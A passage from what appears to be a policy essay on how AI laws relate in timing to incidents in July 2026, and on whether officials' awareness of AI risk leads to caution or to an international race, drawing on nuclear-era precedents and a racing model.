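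Politicians who study these results will learn that it is politically safe to oppose a data center, but almost nothing about whether voters want safety tests for AI models. A company that one county rejects can often build in the next, so local bans may do little for campaigners who hope that fewer data centers will slow progress in AI.

### Laws before and after July 2026

Comparing the dates of laws and incidents is a simple way to test whether governments act only after an incident. A law adopted before July 2026, for example, can't have been a response to the break-in at Hugging Face.

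| Measure | Date | Relation to the July incidents |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | Nearly three years before |
| EU AI Act | Approved by the European Parliament in March 2024 | More than two years before |
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Ten months before |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Seven months before |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed on July 6, 2026 | Days before |
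| White House accord with six companies | September 29, 2026 | About eleven weeks after |

Five of the six measures in the table came before the incidents, and all five are binding laws or orders. The sixth, an accord that followed the incidents, is voluntary. Governments therefore do not appear to need visible harm from advanced AI before they act.

Some of these measures began as responses to visible harms. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, mainly to address biased decisions, unsafe products and surveillance. Negotiators added most of the rules for the largest general-purpose models later, and their talks continued for a year after ChatGPT's release. The California and New York laws are better evidence of foresight, since both deal with catastrophes that haven't happened. They require the largest developers to publish plans for managing such risks and to report serious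 safety incidents.

No disaster explains the state laws, but the release of ChatGPT probably explains some of their timing. According to Hatz and colleagues, the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, an increase of 440%, which implies about 35 the year before. They passed only 14, mostly on particular uses such as deepfakes in political advertising or AI in policing. ChatGPT put AI on the agenda, and specialists had proposals ready, but it did no great damage and so wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Its supporters proposed a milder one a year later, and New York then borrowed parts of it.

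That history fits the older cases, where cost mattered more than visible harm. Publishing a safety plan is cheap for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and none of the American laws limits how capable a model may become.

It is hard to say what produced the accord. It followed the incidents, but also a well-publicized resignation from Anthropic, the companies' own calls for a slowdown and a summer of bad polls. An election was five weeks away. President Trump, who had called the warnings a hoax, may have been responding to all of these. The companies also had reasons to sign, since a voluntary promise can help prevent legislation.

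Early measures don't always last. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute that Biden's government created to test AI models survived under a new name, consistent with Downs's view that institutions set up during a burst of attention tend to outlast it.

Congress has been slower than the states, and Hatz and colleagues call its lack of consensus the biggest obstacle to a comprehensive AI law. Members elected in November take their seats in January 2027, so any effect of the election on federal legislation will come after that.

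### When awareness speeds up a race

A government that understands advanced AI may become more careful, as campaigners usually assume, but it could also decide to build the technology first. A minister convinced by a briefing that AI may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity will also believe that it may be powerful enough to win wars.

The best-known precedent is the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on one. Both men feared the weapon, and their warning helped start the American program that built it. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but by the time the Americans knew this, their project no longer depended on the German threat. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because that threat had gone.

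There are similar examples in AI. The investor Kai-Fu Lee compared the effect of AlphaGo's victories on China to the effect of Sputnik's launch on the United States, and in 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they feared what AI might do if others controlled it.

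*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes its author's recent attempt to use the attention on Claude Mythos to alert officials to the wider danger. The ministers' advisers the author met took cyberattacks more seriously because of Mythos, but their concern went no further, and many asked whether it was just hype. Across the EU, the main result was "a big push for sovereignty", meaning European AI that doesn't depend on America, and safety seemed to become even less of a priority. This is one person's impression, and it suits the essay's argument that campaigners shouldn't wait for a warning shot.

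Whether fear leads to caution depends largely on what officials expect their rivals to do. Suppose a government believes that a race with another country has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it slows down alone, it loses its lead and the risk falls only to 18%, because the other country carries on. If both agree to slow down, the risk falls to 5%. An official who becomes more frightened will want an agreement more, but if she thinks the rival will never sign or will cheat, she may well choose to race.

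*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams that compete to develop AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's progress and their own. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a stronger reason to skimp on safety than a team that knows nothing about either's progress. The model leaves out treaties and inspections, which also depend on knowing what the other side is doing.

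The national security survey shows how closely officials connect the two ideas. Its question about acceptable risk weighed safety against the race by asking how much danger people would tolerate to keep America's lead. Fifty-four percent of respondents expected AI to make a dangerous escalation between the United States and China more likely. Yet the 61% result suggests that there is a limit to the risk many of them would accept to keep the lead.

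Fear has sometimes slowed an arms race. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two superpowers had set up a hotline and signed a treaty against testing nuclear weapons above ground, though they went on building more warheads for decades. ControlAI tries to encourage caution by describing superintelligence as a threat to every country, including the one that builds it. Officials who accept this have less reason to want to win the race, but a briefing could do more harm than good if it convinces them only that the technology is enormously powerful. Counts of lawmakers briefed or statements signed can't show which message officials took away.
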